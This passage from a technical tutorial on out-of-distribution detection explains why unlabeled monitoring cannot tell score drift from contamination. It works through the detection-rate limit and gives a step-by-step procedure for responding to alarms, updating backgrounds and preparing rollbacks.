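### Drift and contamination can look identical

No method without labels can remove this loss of detections completely. Suppose the old threshold flags 10% of ordinary inputs, and 1,450 of 10,000 recent inputs now exceed it. There are at least two possible explanations:

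- **Harmless drift.** All 10,000 inputs are ordinary, and more of them now have high scores.
- **Contamination.** Nothing has drifted. Of 9,500 ordinary inputs, 950 exceed the threshold as usual, and so do 500 OOD inputs whose scores are distributed exactly like those of the 950.

The scores are the same in both cases, so a method without labels must choose the same threshold. To keep the false alarm rate at 10% if the cause is drift, it can flag only 1,000 of the 1,450. If the cause is contamination, it then catches 1,000/1,450 = 69% of the OOD inputs, while someone who knew the cause could keep the old threshold and catch them all. Balachandran proves the general limit on the detection rate,

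α/(π + α(1 − π)),

where π is now the actual OOD share. With α = 0.10 and π = 0.05, this is 0.10/0.145 ≈ 0.69. With a stricter α of 0.01 and the same π, it is only about 0.17.

The 69% limit assumes that the OOD inputs score exactly like the highest-scoring ordinary ones and that the method must maintain its false alarm rate during this kind of drift. Anomalies that score far above all ordinary inputs can be detected more often. As Balachandran acknowledges, CDC may therefore not be nearly optimal on real anomalies, even though its 67% is close to the limit.

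The proof is short enough to check by hand, but the experimental results need independent confirmation because they come from a single-author preprint whose code was not yet public. CDC's guarantee assumes that recent inputs are independent draws from one distribution. Bursts violate this assumption, although CDC's false alarm rate stayed below the target in the tests with bursts too.

Labeling a few inputs can distinguish the two explanations. If the cause is contamination, about 34% of the 1,450 high-scoring inputs are OOD, so a person who checks ten at random has only a 1.5% chance of finding no OOD inputs.

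### From alarm to action

When the alarm rate leaves its expected range in either direction, the following procedure reduces the risk of absorbing anomalies:

1. **Pause automatic updates.** Save the current background and the recent raw inputs.
2. **Run the replay check.** This helps to tell a change in the model from a change in the inputs.
3. **Label a random sample of flagged inputs.** Suppose a system with 10,000 inputs a day raises 3,600 alarms instead of 500. If drift is the cause, almost none of 100 sampled alarms will be OOD. If anomalies are the cause, about 90 will be. Also label some unflagged inputs, especially if alarms have become rarer.
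4. **Choose the least risky update that works.** If the inputs are anomalies, fix their source and leave the background alone. If the model gets the new inputs wrong, retrain it first. If only the model has changed, refit to the stored inputs. Otherwise fit a trial background to vetted recent inputs and compare it with the old one, each with its own recalibrated threshold. If the old one detects test anomalies about as well, a new threshold is enough. Continuous updating makes sense only if drift is too fast for people to keep up with.
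5. **Run the new test beside the old one.** Measure its false alarm rate on fresh vetted inputs, and replay the OOD inputs from the acceptance test and from earlier confirmed alarms. Then inspect a sample of the inputs that only the old test flags, because any absorbed anomalies will be among them. If there are 3,100 of these a day and a random 100 contain no anomaly, up to 3% could still be anomalies, or about 90 a day.
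6. **Prepare a rollback.** Store the model version, layer, origin, background and threshold together, since an old background is useless with a new model. Decide in advance what will trigger a return to the old version, such as a missed anomaly that the old test would have caught.

The engineer should compare each new background with the original as well as with its predecessor. Ten updates that each turn all ten background directions by 1° the same way look harmless one at a time, but together they add up to the 10° turn that made the original test flag 98% of ordinary inputs. If nobody can explain a change of that size, the engineer should go back to the last vetted version.

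Zhu and Chang recompute the reference after an alarm and do not score parts of a system with too few clean records. In their simulation, 17 of 72 parts had too few. An engineer can apply the same rule to classes with too few vetted inputs and list their false alarm rates as unknown. Zhu and Chang tested only whether the software recomputed the reference correctly, using the same stored data, so their experiment does not show that recomputing fixes a stale reference.
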